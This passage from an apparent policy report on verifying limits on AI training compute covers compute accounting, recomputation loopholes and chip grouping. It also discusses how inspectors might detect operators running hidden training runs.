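The zero-knowledge design would benefit more from the fixed order of arithmetic than from the fixed running time. The schedule fixes the order of additions, so much of the 1.6–8.2% overhead of determinism might disappear. The schedule could also help the auditor interpret the traffic recorded by the taps. On a GPU cluster, the communication software decides how to divide results into messages, so matching recorded traffic to particular results is an unsolved problem. Groq's compiler fixes when each vector enters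 each link, so the auditor would know what every part of the traffic should contain.

The proof program would need new rules that reproduce the chip's rounding exactly. The chips would also need to calculate fingerprints during training, and the compiler would have to reserve time and memory for this. Neither design would overcome the shortage of on-chip memory that makes large training runs difficult on this hardware.

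### Accounting for the remaining chip time

Even a perfect record of one training run doesn't rule out a second run. The usual answer is compute accounting, in which an operator accounts for enough of its chips' time to show that too little remains for a forbidden run. Petrie and colleagues propose adding up the receipts for every job and comparing the sum with the data centre's total capacity. The guarantee processors could also confirm when chips were idle or switched off.

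Suppose 16,384 H100s are available for 90 days, or about 35.4 million chip-hours, and an agreement forbids any new run above 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, such a run needs about 7.0 million chip-hours. The operator would have to explain just over 80% of the available time to rule it out. A careful verifier would allow for a more efficient run:

| Utilisation of the forbidden run | Chip-hours it needs | Share of chip time the operator must explain |
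|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 million | more than 80% |
| 60% | 4.7 million | more than 87% |
| 100% | 2.8 million | more than 92% |

Counting hours this way assumes that the chips had no spare capacity while running the declared jobs. If the jobs used 40% of peak throughput for all 90 days, the unused 60% would amount to 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Hidden work would compete for memory and slow the declared jobs, so an operator could use only part of that capacity, but the forbidden run needs less than a seventh of it.

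Scher and Thiergart point out that recomputation creates another gap. An operator could declare that its chips repeated the whole forward pass, but actually store the intermediate results and use the time saved for something else. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the declared recomputation would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a hidden run above the EU threshold. To close this gap, a verifier needs to know how efficiently the declared job could have run. Baker and colleagues list estimating that efficiency and the associated power use among the open research problems.

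A FlexHEG processor that monitored every instruction could detect such a substitution. The zero-knowledge proofs would not detect it, because the declared results stay the same. The taps might record unexplained traffic if the hidden job ran on several nodes, but not if it ran on only one. On a chip with a fixed schedule, the compiled program would show how much capacity the declared job left free, but not whether anything else used it.

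Scher and Thiergart also suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections would carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger exchanges of data in ordinary training. On its own, one group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ operations. This argument holds even if the verifier knows nothing about the programs, but it weakens as developers learn to train over slower connections. The limit could also block legitimate services that handle images or video.

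Chips that are bad at training could be left out of the accounts. Scher and Thiergart list Groq's chip as an inference chip and suggest that some inference chips may be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in an inflexible order. That would be a risky assumption for Groq's chip, because a dense model's training step can follow a fixed order and the newer racks have much more memory.

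For rented chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours billed. Customers could split a training run across several companies, so the companies would need to share their records.

All these accounts cover only chips the verifier knows about. To find hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the hidden site and whether any of them will talk.
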